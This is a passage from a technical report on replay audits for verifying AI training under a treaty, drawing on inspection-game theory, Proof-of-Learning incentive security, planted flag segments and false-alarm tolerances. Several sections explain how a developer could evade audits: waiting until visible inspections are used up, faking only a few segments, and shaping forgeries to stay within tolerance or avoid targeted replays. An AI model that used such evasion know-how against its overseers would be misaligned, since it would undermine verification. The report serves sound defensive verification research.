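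| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The entries in the left column depend on what happens in period 2. If the inspector has used its inspection and found nothing, the party can violate safely in period 2, which gives −1. If the inspector has saved it, the party would certainly be caught violating in period 2, so it complies, which gives 0.

Let x be the probability that the inspector inspects in period 1. The inspector's average score is −x if the party complies in period 1, and x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, if the party violates then. These scores are equal when x = 1/3, where both are −1/3. The same calculation for the inspected party gives a 1/3 probability of violating in period 1.

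The inspector therefore saves its inspection for later two times in three, and still loses on average. If it inspects early, the party can cheat later without being inspected, and waiting until the end leaves the first period uninspected.

### What happens when the violator can count

von Stengel gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. With T periods, m inspections and one intended violation, the violator's expected payoff is

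G × C(T − 1, m) / S,

where S is the sum, for i from 0 to m, of C(T, i) × (L/G)^(m − i). With two periods, one inspection and equal gain and loss, S is 1 + 2 = 3, and the formula returns the 1/3 found above.

In the running example, where the loss is nine times the gain, the violator's expected payoff with one inspection over ten periods is 9/19 of its gain, or 47 percent. Two inspections reduce this to 17 percent and three to 4 percent. The payoff stays above zero as long as there are fewer inspections than periods.

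Most of the damage occurs because the violator can see each inspection. If it could not, the inspector could choose one of the ten periods at random, and a violation in any period would have a 10 percent chance of being detected, which is exactly the threshold at which violating is worth 0. A violator who can see inspections waits until the inspector has used its only one before violating. To make waiting less attractive, the inspector has to save the inspection for the last period with probability 10/19, which leaves a probability of only 1/19 for each earlier period.

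Leadership works less well here than in the game with a single audit decision, because it delays violations but does not stop them. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the inspected party complies as long as any inspections remain and violates as soon as they run out. The announcement still helps the inspector. In the two-period game, if the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 1/2 from a caught one, commitment reduces its average loss from 2/3 to 1/3.

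Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards. His example is a state that steals nuclear material bit by bit, where the theft that completes a bomb is worth the most. The violator keeps the rewards of earlier successes, and the game ends when the inspector first catches a violation. The inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations the violator intends or has already carried out. This is useful because an inspector usually doesn't know what happened in the periods it left unchecked.

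The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the reward that violation would have brought. Von Stengel proves that under any other penalty rule, the best schedule depends on how many violations remain. The condition fits AI training badly. Most of the value of a forbidden run may come at its end, when the model becomes useful, and a developer caught early would then face almost no penalty under a proportional rule. A treaty would probably punish early fakes more heavily, and its inspectors could then no longer use a schedule that works regardless of the violator's progress.

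The best inspection plan depends just as much on what happens after a catch. Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a game in which a smuggler with truckloads of toxic waste pays a penalty each time the inspector catches one, then carries on. With 20 days, 20 truckloads, one inspection and equal stakes, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game with the same number of days and equal stakes, the probability is 1/21. A catch in that game ends it, and the violator loses all its future opportunities, so a much smaller risk on any one day is enough. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider von Stengel's version the better model of arms control. It also seems closer to a replay audit, since an inspector who had found one forged segment would be unlikely to let the run continue under the old sampling plan.

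### Auditing during a long training run

A developer can count audits in the same way if the inspector replays a fixed number of segments during training. Nguyen and colleagues warn about a developer who fakes everything after the tenth audited segment, which corresponds to the last stage of Dresher's game, when no inspections remain.

Replay has one advantage over Dresher's inspections: it can look back. If the developer has committed to its checkpoints and kept the files, the inspector can still draw a first-week segment in the last week. It can therefore save all its draws for the end, when every segment is at risk and the developer gains nothing by counting how many draws remain. Avenhaus and Okada similarly argue that an inspector who gathers evidence over several stages may as well wait for all of it before raising an alarm if early detection brings no benefit.

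With AI training, though, early detection probably helps, because a developer who has finished and copied a forbidden model may keep much of the gain from it. Avenhaus describes a comparable arrangement for nuclear and chemical plants. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and weaker inspections during the year serve only to find it sooner. The violator's gain grows with the time until detection. If the penalty is larger than the gain from a whole year of undetected cheating, the plant's operator complies even without the earlier inspections; otherwise, they are needed. By analogy, a replay audit at the end of a run may be enough when the penalty clearly outweighs the value of a finished model, but a developer that could profit even after being caught has to be audited during the run.

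If the inspector doesn't fix the number of audits, the developer gains nothing by counting them. Suppose a public draw in each of ten periods decides whether to audit, with a 10 percent chance each time. The next period then carries the threshold risk however many audits have already taken place. The inspector still carries out one audit per run on average, but the number varies. About 35 percent of runs would get no audit and about 7 percent would get three or more, so the inspector needs spare capacity. If it had capacity for only three, the developer would see them all used up before the last period in about one run in twenty, and could then cheat safely. Von Stengel mentions a possible extension of his model in which a treaty specifies an overall inspection frequency instead of a fixed number.

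Hiding the audits would also work. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates inspections that the operator can observe, such as site visits, from those it cannot, such as remote surveillance. Replay could belong to either group. If the developer has to fetch the files for each chosen segment, it learns about every audit. If it routinely deposits all its files in a sealed cluster that both sides trust, the inspector could replay some segments without revealing which ones or how many. That would require more storage, and the inspector would have to wait until the run ended to publish its random draws.

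## How much replay is enough when the cheater chooses how much to fake?

The deterrence threshold applied to a violation of fixed size, such as 20 faked segments in a run of 1,000, but a developer can choose how much to fake. Faking more brings a larger gain but also gives the inspector more fakes to find. If the two rise together, an audit that deters the smallest violation may deter larger ones too.

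Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, work this out for a developer that cheats to save computing power. They study a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Bitcoin's computers compete to solve puzzles that have no other use. Zhao and colleagues want to reward computers for training AI models for customers instead, which tempts their operators to claim the reward without doing all the training.

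### The payoff from partial honesty

Suppose that training the whole run honestly costs M and earns a reward R. Before starting, the developer deposits a stake of γR, which it forfeits if the audit catches it. It then trains a fraction ρ of the segments honestly and fakes the rest, which Zhao and colleagues assume costs nothing. Let Q(ρ) be its chance of passing the audit. If nobody else is competing for the reward, its expected payoff is

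u(ρ) = Q(ρ)R − (1 − Q(ρ))γR − ρM.

The trainer's payoff depends on the expected reward, the expected loss of the stake and the cost of the training actually done. Zhao and colleagues call an audit incentive-secure if complete honesty earns a positive payoff, and strictly more than any partial honesty. Some forgeries may still succeed, as long as attempting them earns less on average than complete honesty. They settle for this weaker aim because researchers had already broken Proof-of-Learning and argued that proving a repaired version secure would require a much better theory of deep learning.

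The protocol also drops the tolerance for differences between replayed and recorded weights, which earlier forgers had exploited. It fixes the random seed that determines the order of the data, so an honest replay should reproduce the recorded weights exactly.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments that each cost 1 to train, and the reward is 2,000, twice the total cost. An honest developer earns 1,000. With one replay and no stake, each faked segment saves 1 but adds a 0.1 percent risk of losing the 2,000, an expected loss of 2. Each faked segment therefore lowers the developer's expected profit by 1.

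This is a kept-gain case, because a caught developer forfeits the reward but keeps the computing power it saved. Deterring a developer from faking k segments takes a detection probability of at least k/2,000. A single replay detects the faking with probability k/1,000, which is twice that minimum however many segments the developer fakes.

| Segments faked | Payoff with 1 replay, no stake | Payoff with 16 replays, no stake | Payoff with 1 replay, stake equal to the reward |
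|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 | 969 | 997 |
| 10 | 990 | 711 | 970 |
| 100 | 900 | −534 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |

### The two theorems

Zhao and colleagues prove one theorem for audits without a stake and one for audits with a stake. In both, β is M/R, the training cost as a share of the reward, and κ is the chance that replaying a fake exposes it. λ is an upper bound on how much faking can raise a developer's chance of finishing first, and is zero if there is no race.

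Without a stake, n replays are enough if honest training is profitable by a small margin and

n ≥ max{2(λ + β)/(βκ), 2 ln(N/β)/κ}.

In the example β is 1/2, κ is 1 and λ is 0. The second term is the larger, at 2 ln(2,000) = 15.2, so the theorem asks for 16 replays. With a stake, the condition is

n > max{β/(γκ), λ/κ}.

If the stake equals the reward, γ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.5, so one replay is enough. A very large stake would make deterrence easy, but the developer has to deposit the money in advance, and Zhao and colleagues want to keep the deposit small.

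A developer that fakes a single segment, the smallest violation, passes an audit of 16 replays 98.4 percent of the time. The audit still deters this cheating, because it saves the developer 1 and carries a 1.6 percent risk of losing 2,000, an average loss of 32.

The replay counts in the theorems are sufficient but not necessary. In the table, one replay without a stake already makes honesty the best choice. The theorem gives 16, partly because, for developers that fake at least half the run, the proof combines the best chance of passing with the lowest training cost in that group, although no single developer has both. The resulting count grows slowly with the length of the run, reaching 30 for a million segments.

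Without a race or a stake, a developer does best by faking either nothing or everything, because each fake saves the same amount of computing power but the first few reduce the chance of passing the most. A completely fake run passes with probability (1 − κ)^n, so honesty is the better choice if (1 − κ)^n × R is less than R − M. If replays expose every fake they draw, one replay is enough. If they expose only half, a developer that fakes everything earns 1,000 on average with one replay, the same as an honest developer, and 500 with two.

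A race makes cheating more attractive, because a developer that skips training also finishes sooner. Suppose the chance of finishing first is e^(−ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the run actually trained. An honest developer then wins 37 percent of the time, and one that fakes half the run wins 61 percent. Losers stop training as soon as someone else wins. With one replay and no stake, an honest developer earns 104 on average and one that fakes half the run earns 213. A second replay makes honesty the best choice again.

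### Paying inspectors to look for nothing

These results assume that the inspector does the replays. On a blockchain, the inspectors, whom Zhao and colleagues call verifiers, are other participants working for pay. They face the verifier's dilemma, the temptation to skip checks that never find anything.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking costs anything and verifiers can report only "pass" or "fail", no payment scheme has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the developer and the verifier are both honest. If the developer is honest, an honest check always ends in a pass, so the verifier would do better to report a pass without checking, which earns the same payment at lower cost.

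Paying verifiers a bonus for catching cheats doesn't remove the problem. A second theorem shows that a verifier does best by not checking whenever the share of developers who cheat is below the cost of replaying one segment divided by the extra payment for a catch. If a replay costs 1 and a catch pays 100 more than a pass, verifiers stop checking once fewer than one developer in a hundred cheats. This threshold is the ratio c/B from the mixed equilibrium, where the inspector keeps auditing only because some parties violate.

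The remedy is to plant something in honest runs for verifiers to find. The protocol allows three random seeds for each segment, a normal one and two alternatives. The developer secretly chooses a share of its segments, trains each of them with one of the alternative seeds and commits to the list before the audit. Zhao and colleagues call these segments flags. Flags are genuine training on the same data in a different order, so they don't damage the model. A verifier has to report which seed the developer used for each segment it checks, and can find out reliably only by replaying the segment.

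Each correctly identified flag earns a bonus, and each wrong report costs twice the bonus. Suppose that replaying a segment costs 1, a fifth of the segments are flags, and the bonus is 11, about the lowest that Zhao and colleagues' formula allows. An honest verifier needs a second replay for each flag, so it spends 1.2 per segment and earns 2.2 in bonuses, for a profit of 1. A verifier that always reports "normal" without replaying anything loses 4.4 per segment. Both figures hold when no developer cheats, a case in which an ordinary bonus fails. The scheme uses two alternative seeds because with only one, a verifier could report a flag whenever the normal seed failed, without doing a second replay.

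The flags make detection less reliable, however, because a cheat can list a faked segment as a flag. A verifier that finds no match with the normal seed tries one of the two alternatives. If that fails too, it assumes the other would match, since it expects developers to be honest, so it contradicts the cheat's list only half the time. Five verifiers replay the same segments, and at least three must agree with the developer's list, which also gives κ = 1/2. In the example, the number of replays that the theorems require rises from 16 to 31 without a stake and from 1 to 2 with a stake. If one of the five verifiers colludes with the developer, κ falls to 5/16, and each verifier has to replay 60 percent more segments. If two collude, κ falls to 1/8, and each has to replay four times as many segments as with no collusion.

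Under a treaty, planted flags could also show whether the inspector replayed the segments that a public random draw selected. A rival government could compare the inspector's report with the developer's list of flags. The developer would have to keep that list secret from the inspector, but a developer that wanted a careless inspector would have a reason to leak it.

### Experiments on small image models

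Zhao and colleagues tested the full protocol with two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs), on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Each run had 1,000 segments, and each segment was one pass through the data. A fifth of the segments were flags, the reward was twice the training cost, and there was no stake. Five verifiers each replayed between 1 and 50 segments.

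Five of the six kinds of attack, including submitting a model trained earlier, stealing someone else's model and filling the record with random updates, never succeeded. These attacks falsify every segment, so even one replay exposes them. The sixth was to train some segments honestly and fake the others, and its success depended on the share of fakes and the number of replays. With 50 replays per verifier, the system caught almost all such attempts. With 10 or more, a developer lost money unless it trained at least 90 percent of the segments honestly. Without a race, complete honesty was most profitable even with one replay, although the theorem requires 31.

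Training took 2,782 seconds on average, and replaying 50 segments of an honest run took each verifier 171 seconds, or 6.1 percent as long. This is higher than the 5 percent share of segments replayed because verifiers have to replay flagged segments a second time. Five verifiers each do this work, so the whole audit uses about 31 percent as much computation as the training. For the CIFAR model, each verifier also had to receive 658 megabytes of files, 18 percent of the data that the training generated.

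In experiments on one machine, where differences between types of hardware don't arise, the protocol caught fakes about as well as the sampling arithmetic predicts. The experiments can't show whether people facing these payoffs would choose to be honest, because the researchers chose the attacks themselves.

### Separate tasks instead of a race

Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) build on this protocol in *SEDULity* but remove the race. They object that when several participants train the same model, only the winner's work is useful. If everyone is honest, the participant with the most computing power should always win, so the others have a reason to cheat. Their system randomly assigns each participant its own training task. Five verifiers check each group of 20 trainers, and each verifier draws its own segments. If each verifier replays one segment, together they cover about five, whereas in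 the earlier protocol they all replay the same one.

Cao and colleagues also measure the payoff per unit of time. A developer that fakes half a run finishes in half the time and can start another task. In the example with one replay and no stake, it earns 500 instead of 1,000 but takes half as long, so it does exactly as well as an honest developer. A second replay breaks the tie in favour of honesty. Accordingly, their theorem requires at least two replays, honest training that is profitable, and a penalty, as a share of the task reward, of at least

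γ = (1 − κ)^n / (1 − (1 − κ)^n).

This is the penalty at which a completely fake run earns nothing on average, since it passes with probability (1 − κ)^n and otherwise incurs the penalty. If replays expose every fake they draw (κ = 1), no penalty is needed. If planted flags reduce κ to 1/2, the required penalty is 1/(2^n − 1) of the reward, and each extra replay roughly halves it, from a third of the reward with two replays to about 3 percent with five.

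A simulation with 1,000 participants gave similar results. With one replay per verifier and no penalty, developers earned more on average by training all or none of the run honestly than by training only part of it honestly. A penalty of 5 percent of the reward was enough to make honesty the best choice. The simulation used artificial workloads and trained no models, so it tested the incentives and the scheduling but not whether the replays work.

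### When the violator wants a capability

Under both protocols, a cheater can lose a reward, and in the theorems without a stake, that is the only punishment. A company that trains a model for its own use gets no payment from the inspector to lose. A treaty could replace that payment with something else valuable, such as permission to sell the model, that depends on passing the audit. Without that or a penalty, a developer has nothing to lose by cheating, so even certain detection won't deter it.

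The larger difficulty is that the cheater's gain in these theorems is the money saved on training, so a developer that fakes one segment in a thousand saves only a thousandth of the training cost. A treaty violator may instead want a forbidden capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, and may be willing to spend more on forging the record than honest training would cost. If a short stretch of training on forbidden data is enough to produce that capability, the violator can get the whole benefit by faking a few segments.

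Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a replay audit for companies that pay others to train their models, allow for this kind of gain. They add a private value V, which the developer obtains only if the deviation goes undetected. Let s be the training cost saved and S the penalty. Setting aside their allowance for false alarms, honesty pays better when

p(R + S) > s + (1 − p)V,

which gives a threshold of

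p* = (s + V) / (R + S + V).

When V is zero, the threshold is proportional to the computation saved, as in the market. A large V keeps the threshold high even if the developer saves almost nothing. Suppose the penalty in the example equals the reward of 2,000, and a forbidden capability is worth 10,000. The threshold is then about 71 percent, however few segments the violator has to fake. If replaying a faked segment always exposes it, 13 replays would deter a violator that has to fake 100 segments. It would take 61 replays if the violator has to fake 20 segments, 222 if it has to fake 5 and 715 if it has to fake only one.

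With 16 replays, a developer that fakes 5 segments is caught less than 8 percent of the time and earns about 9,900 on average, ten times what honesty earns. Deterring it without more replays would require raising the penalty from 2,000 to about 117,000. If a violator can keep a copy of the model after being caught, it also keeps the whole 10,000. It then loses only the reward and the penalty, 4,000 in total, so no replay rate deters it if the penalty stays at 2,000.

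To set a replay rate, an inspector therefore needs to know the smallest number of segments that could produce the forbidden capability. Recording checkpoints more often might help, because the same stretch of training would then cover more segments. If each segment were split into ten, a violator that needed to fake 5 segments out of 1,000 would need to fake 50 out of 10,000. If the inspector still replayed each group of ten as a block, it would have to replay about the same share of the run as before. Drawing the shorter segments independently would spread the same amount of replay over more of the run, making it more likely to catch a fake.

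In this example, replaying 248 of the shorter segments is enough. This takes as much computing power as replaying about 25 of the original segments, 222 of which would otherwise be needed. The developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints, and the advantage disappears if the developer can confine the forgery to a few of the shorter segments.

Zhao and colleagues recognise that some developers have outside motives, and mention an intern from whom ByteDance sought damages over an attack on its model training. They argue that such a developer can't fake much of a run. With 50 replays and κ at 1/2, a developer that fakes more than about 120 of 1,000 segments passes a verifier's check at most 5 percent of the time, but one that fakes only 5 passes about 88 percent of the time. They suggest that developers also publish a compressed record of the weights, so that verifiers can replay the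 segments with unusually large changes first. Verifiers targeted large changes in the original Proof-of-Learning scheme too, and forgers learned to avoid them, so targeted replays could supplement random draws but not replace them.

### Keeping violations small

Some developers will cheat despite the audit, and the penalty then affects how much they fake. Economists call an incentive to keep an offence small "marginal deterrence". Stigler's thief lacked it because he faced the same punishment for any theft. Random sampling provides some marginal deterrence even when the penalty is the same for any amount of faking.

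That effect fades as the violation grows. In the table, a developer facing 16 replays and no stake loses 534 on average by faking 100 segments but breaks even by faking all 1,000. At 100 fakes, its chance of being caught is already 82 percent, so further fakes save computing power and add little risk.

A flat penalty can also make the larger violation more attractive when the inspector makes few replays. Suppose the inspector makes 6 replays, and a developer gains 2 from faking 20 segments and 4 from faking 40, provided it escapes detection. If the penalty is 9 in either case, the smaller violation is worth 0.74 on average and the larger one 1.17, so the developer fakes 40. If the treaty raises the penalty for the larger violation to 15, that violation's average value falls to −0.14 and the developer fakes only 20.

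Graduated penalties require the inspector to know how much the developer faked, and 6 replays aren't enough to distinguish 20 fakes from 40. But the inspector can replay many more segments after the first confirmed fake, so it would need the extra replays only in runs where it had already found a violation.

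## How should replay rates be set when honest runs can raise alarms?

In the calculations so far, only a violation could raise an alarm. In practice, a replay of an honest run can also fail to match the record, so an inspector who punishes every mismatch will sometimes punish a developer who complied. This is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence because complying is worth less to a developer who may be punished anyway.

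### Why an honest replay may not match

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so changing the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

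An AI chip does many additions in parallel, and its software may order them differently between runs. Developers can keep the software's order the same, but part of the order depends on the chip's design. Badash and colleagues found that Nvidia's Ampere chips add products to a running total eight at a time, while the newer Hopper chips add sixteen at once and keep one more bit of precision. An honest run on an Ampere chip will therefore not always match an honest replay on a Hopper chip. Faulty hardware and corrupted files can also cause mismatches, either in the original training or in the replay.

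One remedy is to make training exactly repeatable. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does this for LoRA fine-tuning, which adapts an existing language model by training a small set of extra weights. The scheme fixes the order of the arithmetic, saves the state of the random-number generator along with the weights, and replays the run on the same type of chip with the same software. Any mismatch then counts as a failure. For models with 7 billion weights, the scheme slowed training by 13 to 50 percent, almost entirely because of the fixed-order arithmetic.

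Badash and colleagues would leave training unchanged and have the inspector emulate the developer's chip on an ordinary processor. Emulation is slow, requires the inspector to know which chip the developer used, and so far covers only matrix multiplication.

Otherwise the inspector has to accept small mismatches. A narrower tolerance flags more honest segments but lets fewer fakes through. Nguyen and colleagues had the inspector replay segments of its own honest run and set the tolerance at ten times the largest mismatch it found. For small image classifiers, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, on a scale where a segment with no training at all scores 1. At the upper end, a fake segment could differ greatly from the replay and still pass.

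Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, measured how much the choice of tolerance matters for inference, which is running a finished model rather than training one. They derived some tolerances from the theory of rounding errors and others from the differences they observed between four types of Nvidia chip, multiplied by three for safety. For language models, the observed differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. They then tried to alter a model's answer by making small changes to the intermediate results that stayed within the tolerance. None of these attacks succeeded against the tolerances based on observed differences. Against theoretical tolerances that rounding errors should almost never exceed, up to 2.4 percent succeeded on a model with 8 billion weights. Against tolerances wide enough for the worst possible rounding errors, up to 59 percent succeeded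 on an older model, BERT-large.

### Inspection as a statistical test

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a plant's books with its measured stocks, because a shortfall may be theft or measurement error. Avenhaus and colleagues model such an inspection as a statistical test inside a game. The inspector chooses a rule for raising an alarm. That rule has a false-alarm probability, a, which is the chance that the whole audit accuses an honest party, and a non-detection probability, 1 − p.

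Suppose the inspector fixes the false-alarm probability, a. If both sides' payoffs depend on the alarm rule only through its error rates, the two sides then disagree only about the non-detection probability, which the inspector wants low and the violator wants high. When the inspector knows how the violator would forge the record, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the best rule is to raise an alarm when the evidence is sufficiently more likely under forgery than under honesty. If larger mismatches point more strongly to forgery, this amounts to setting a tolerance and raising an alarm when the mismatch exceeds it.

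Because the violator chooses the forgery, the best test for a given false-alarm probability is also the equilibrium test only if it is best against the forgery the violator would choose in response. A simple tolerance for mismatch can meet this condition. If every forger wants the smallest mismatch it can manage, the violator's best reply to any tolerance is the closest possible forgery, so the inspector can set the tolerance against that forgery.

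A test designed to catch one kind of forgery can do worse than uniform sampling when the violator switches to another. Xia and colleagues direct most of their replays at training steps where the developer's own reports look unusual. In runs of 200 steps with five tampered ones, uniform sampling needs 74 draws for a 90 percent chance of hitting a tampered step. The targeted method needed only 19 when the developer quadrupled the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment. When the developer skipped updates instead, it needed 92 in two of three runs. It also needed 92 when Xia and colleagues replaced the suspicious reports with smooth ones, as a cheating developer might. Uniform sampling needs 74 draws in all three cases, so it is safer against a developer that knows the targeting rule.

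Fixing a and minimising non-detection also works only if every forgery carries the same gain and the same penalty. Gains and penalties usually vary when a developer can choose how much to fake.

### The deterrence threshold with false alarms

Let K be what an honest party loses when the inspector falsely accuses it. Complying now pays −aK on average instead of 0. Violating still pays (1 − p)G − pL, so the deterrence condition becomes

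p(G + L) ≥ G + aK.

With G = 1 and L = K = 9, a false-alarm probability of 5 percent raises the threshold from 10 to 14.5 percent. An honest developer now loses 0.45 on average, so a violator must expect to lose at least that much to be deterred.

A harsher penalty lowers the threshold but raises the honest party's average loss. If L and K both rise from 9 to 99, the threshold falls to about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent if there were no false alarms. When L equals K, the threshold never falls below 5 percent, however large the penalty, because a violator must be more likely to be accused than an honest party. The honest party's average loss rises from 0.45 to 4.95, almost five times what a successful violation would earn.

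An honest party may then prefer to leave the agreement. If membership is worth W to it, the party stays only if W is at least aK. With W = 2, it would accept a penalty of 9 but not one of 99. Honest members leave such an agreement first if they value it no more than a cheat does, because they risk false alarms with no chance of gaining from cheating.

Yao and colleagues include both conditions in their payment scheme for inference. A cheating provider saves computing costs whether or not it is caught, so the penalty must exceed the saving divided by p − a. If p is 5 percent and there are no false alarms, the penalty must be more than 20 times the saving. It must be more than 25 times the saving if a is 1 percent, and more than 100 times if a is 4 percent. At 4 percent, an honest provider loses an average of more than four times the saving per job, so it will take the job only if its profit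 covers that loss.

### How false alarms accumulate

An audit with more replays has more chances to go wrong. If each honest replay mismatches with probability f, independently of the others, then

a = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.6 percent with 6 replays and 9.5 percent with 100. Keeping the chance below 1 percent with 100 replays requires an f of about 0.01 percent. False alarms also accumulate over audits. If a is 5 percent, an honest developer audited 20 times has a 64 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once.

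The higher threshold doesn't always require more replays, because a violator can also suffer a false alarm on a genuine segment. In the earlier run of 1,000 segments with 20 fakes, if the comparison exposes every fake and f is 0.85 percent, an inspector who replays six segments accuses an honest developer 5 percent of the time and a violator 15.9 percent of the time, which is above the threshold of 14.5 percent. Five replays are not enough, so the inspector needs six, the same number as without false alarms. When K equals L, false alarms hurt both kinds of developer equally, so they cancel out of the calculation.

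They don't cancel if an honest developer loses more from an accusation than a violator does. This happens when a caught violator keeps its gain, or when an honest developer has a better reputation to lose. If K is 18 instead of 9, the inspector in this example needs at least 10 replays and at most 61. With 62 or more, an honest developer faces a false accusation in at least 41 percent of audits, and cheating becomes the better choice again. Replaying more can therefore weaken deterrence when honest runs raise alarms.

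### Choosing the tolerance and the number of replays

The inspector can now weigh the costs. Let c be the cost of a replay and H the cost to the inspector of a false accusation, including the investigation and the damage to the agreement. H is separate from K, which falls on the accused. The inspector chooses the tolerance and the number of replays, n, to

minimise cn + Ha, subject to p(G + L) ≥ G + aK.

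It must also keep aK below W if it wants honest parties to stay.

Suppose that mismatch scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for honest segments and 3 for faked ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. These curves are invented, but they represent the overlap between honest noise and good forgeries. As before, 20 of 1,000 segments are fake, G is 1, and L and K are 9. Each replay costs 1.

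| Tolerance | Honest replays that mismatch | Fakes exposed when drawn | Replays needed | False-alarm probability | Total cost if H = 100 | Total cost if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 7 | 14.9% | 21.9 | 155.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 69% | 8 | 4.9% | 12.9 | 56.6 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 11 | 1.5% | 12.5 | 25.7 |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 31% | 17 | 0.4% | 17.4 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% | 34 | 0.1% | 34.1 | 35.1 |

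If a false accusation costs as much as 100 replays, the best of these tolerances is 3. Half the fakes the inspector draws then pass, so it draws more segments to compensate. If a false accusation costs as much as 1,000 replays, the inspector should widen the tolerance to 3.5 and run 17 replays. In both cases, a fairly tolerant comparison with more replays works better than a strict comparison with few.

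This advice applies only if the violator needs many fakes. If one is enough, the inspector needs a strict comparison, so that a replay that happens to pick the fake is likely to detect it. The violator may also be able to choose how closely its fakes match. If it can lower their scores from 3 to 1, hardly any exceed a tolerance of 3.5, and 17 replays no longer deter it.

### Replaying a suspect segment before accusing

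These costs assume that the inspector accuses the developer at the first mismatch. The inspector could instead replay that segment a second time and accuse only if the mismatch recurs.

At the tolerance of 2, which produced far too many false alarms, requiring both replays to fail lowers an honest segment's chance of failing from 2.3 percent to 0.05 percent, if the noise in the two replays is independent. It also lowers the chance of exposing a fake from 84 to 71 percent, so the inspector needs 8 initial replays instead of 7. Honest runs need only 0.18 extra replays on average, and the false-alarm probability falls from 14.9 to 0.4 percent. The total cost is 8.6 with H at 100 and 12.3 with H at 1,000, compared with 12.5 and 20.9 for the best single-replay rule in the table at each H.

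A second replay helps only if the error arose in the first replay. If a memory fault corrupted the original training, the error is in the record, and every correct replay will fail to match it. If half of the false mismatches have this cause, the false-alarm probability with two replays is 8.9 percent, and the total cost with H at 100 rises to 17.1. The inspector would then do better with a single replay and a wider tolerance. If it does use a second replay, it should run it on a different machine, because a faulty chip may produce the same wrong result twice.

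Yao and colleagues use a more elaborate second stage. When a challenger finds a mismatch, the challenger and the provider compare intermediate results until they narrow the disagreement to a single operation. If that operation's result lies outside the theoretical limit for rounding errors, the provider loses. Otherwise a committee repeats the operation and votes, using the narrower tolerances. In tests on four models, the search required the challenger to do between 0.4 and 1.2 times the computation of running the whole model once. A challenger whose accusation fails loses a deposit, which discourages careless or malicious accusations. An AI treaty might need a similar rule, since a rival state could gain from accusing an honest one.

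For replayed training, the same search could find the exact step where the developer's record and the inspector's result diverge. That would help investigators distinguish one corrupted number from a segment the developer never trained.

### Measured error rates

Few experiments have measured false alarms, and only some of them involved training. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) tested a workflow in which a language model answers questions in its own words, rather than training or a model's exact outputs. The table compares the results, and its last column gives the highest false-alarm rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence, if every check is independent.

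| Source | Honest computation checked | Checks | False alarms | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Training: simulated records | 15,000 | 0 | 0.02% |
| Xia and colleagues | Training: fine-tuning steps | 2,100 | 0 | 0.14% |
| Xia and colleagues | Training: full audits of one run | 29 | 0 | 9.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training: small image classifiers | 135 | about 3% | 7% |
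| Yao and colleagues | Inference: model inputs | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Alimoğlu | Workflow: questions | 15 | 1 | 28% |

The figure that looks most impressive, 0 in 15,000, comes from Xia and colleagues' simulation of sampling strategies, which did not include the noise that real chips introduce. The bound of 0.02 percent therefore applies to the simulation and not to replay on hardware.

Their experiments exactly reproduced all 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and 29 full audits of an honest run on a smaller model raised no false alarms. Those 29 audits alone can't rule out a false-alarm probability of nearly 10 percent, twice the rate in the earlier example. They are also weaker evidence than audits of 29 separate runs would be, because they all used the same training run. Every replay used matching chips and software. An inspector with different chips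 should expect mismatches if the rule demands exact agreement.

In their ten-segment audits of very small models, Nguyen and colleagues had no false alarms in 135 honest runs of a simple classifier or in 135 of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. With image classifiers, the chip did not repeat the arithmetic exactly, and about 3 percent of honest runs failed the replay. A separate statistical check raised the share of honest runs rejected to 4.4 percent.

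If those failures were independent, 3 percent per audit would mean about 0.3 percent per replay, and an audit of 100 replays would fail 26 percent of the time. But the inspector set the tolerance for each group of runs from one reference run. When Nguyen and colleagues trained new reference runs for the medium-sized models, the replay false alarms disappeared. A badly chosen tolerance can thus cause repeated false alarms, which the inspector can reduce by calibrating on several reference runs.

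Badash and colleagues tested their imitation of Nvidia's arithmetic on 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices and matched the chip exactly each time. They also reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. These results are good evidence that different chips need not cause false alarms in matrix multiplication. They don't provide a false-alarm rate for an audit, because the team has not yet replayed a full model and the method doesn't cover all of a model's operations.

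In their inference tests, Yao and colleagues ran 1,000 inputs honestly through each of three models, and no disputes arose. Training may produce more false alarms, because small differences accumulate from step to step, whereas in inference each input starts afresh.

### Why repeating a check may not expose a fake

Alimoğlu's workflow had much more variation, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. He measured how far apart two answers were in meaning and chose a fixed tolerance from one set of questions. On new questions, this tolerance accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. The 45 honest pairs came from only 15 questions, so the table counts the one wrongly rejected pair as 1 in 15.

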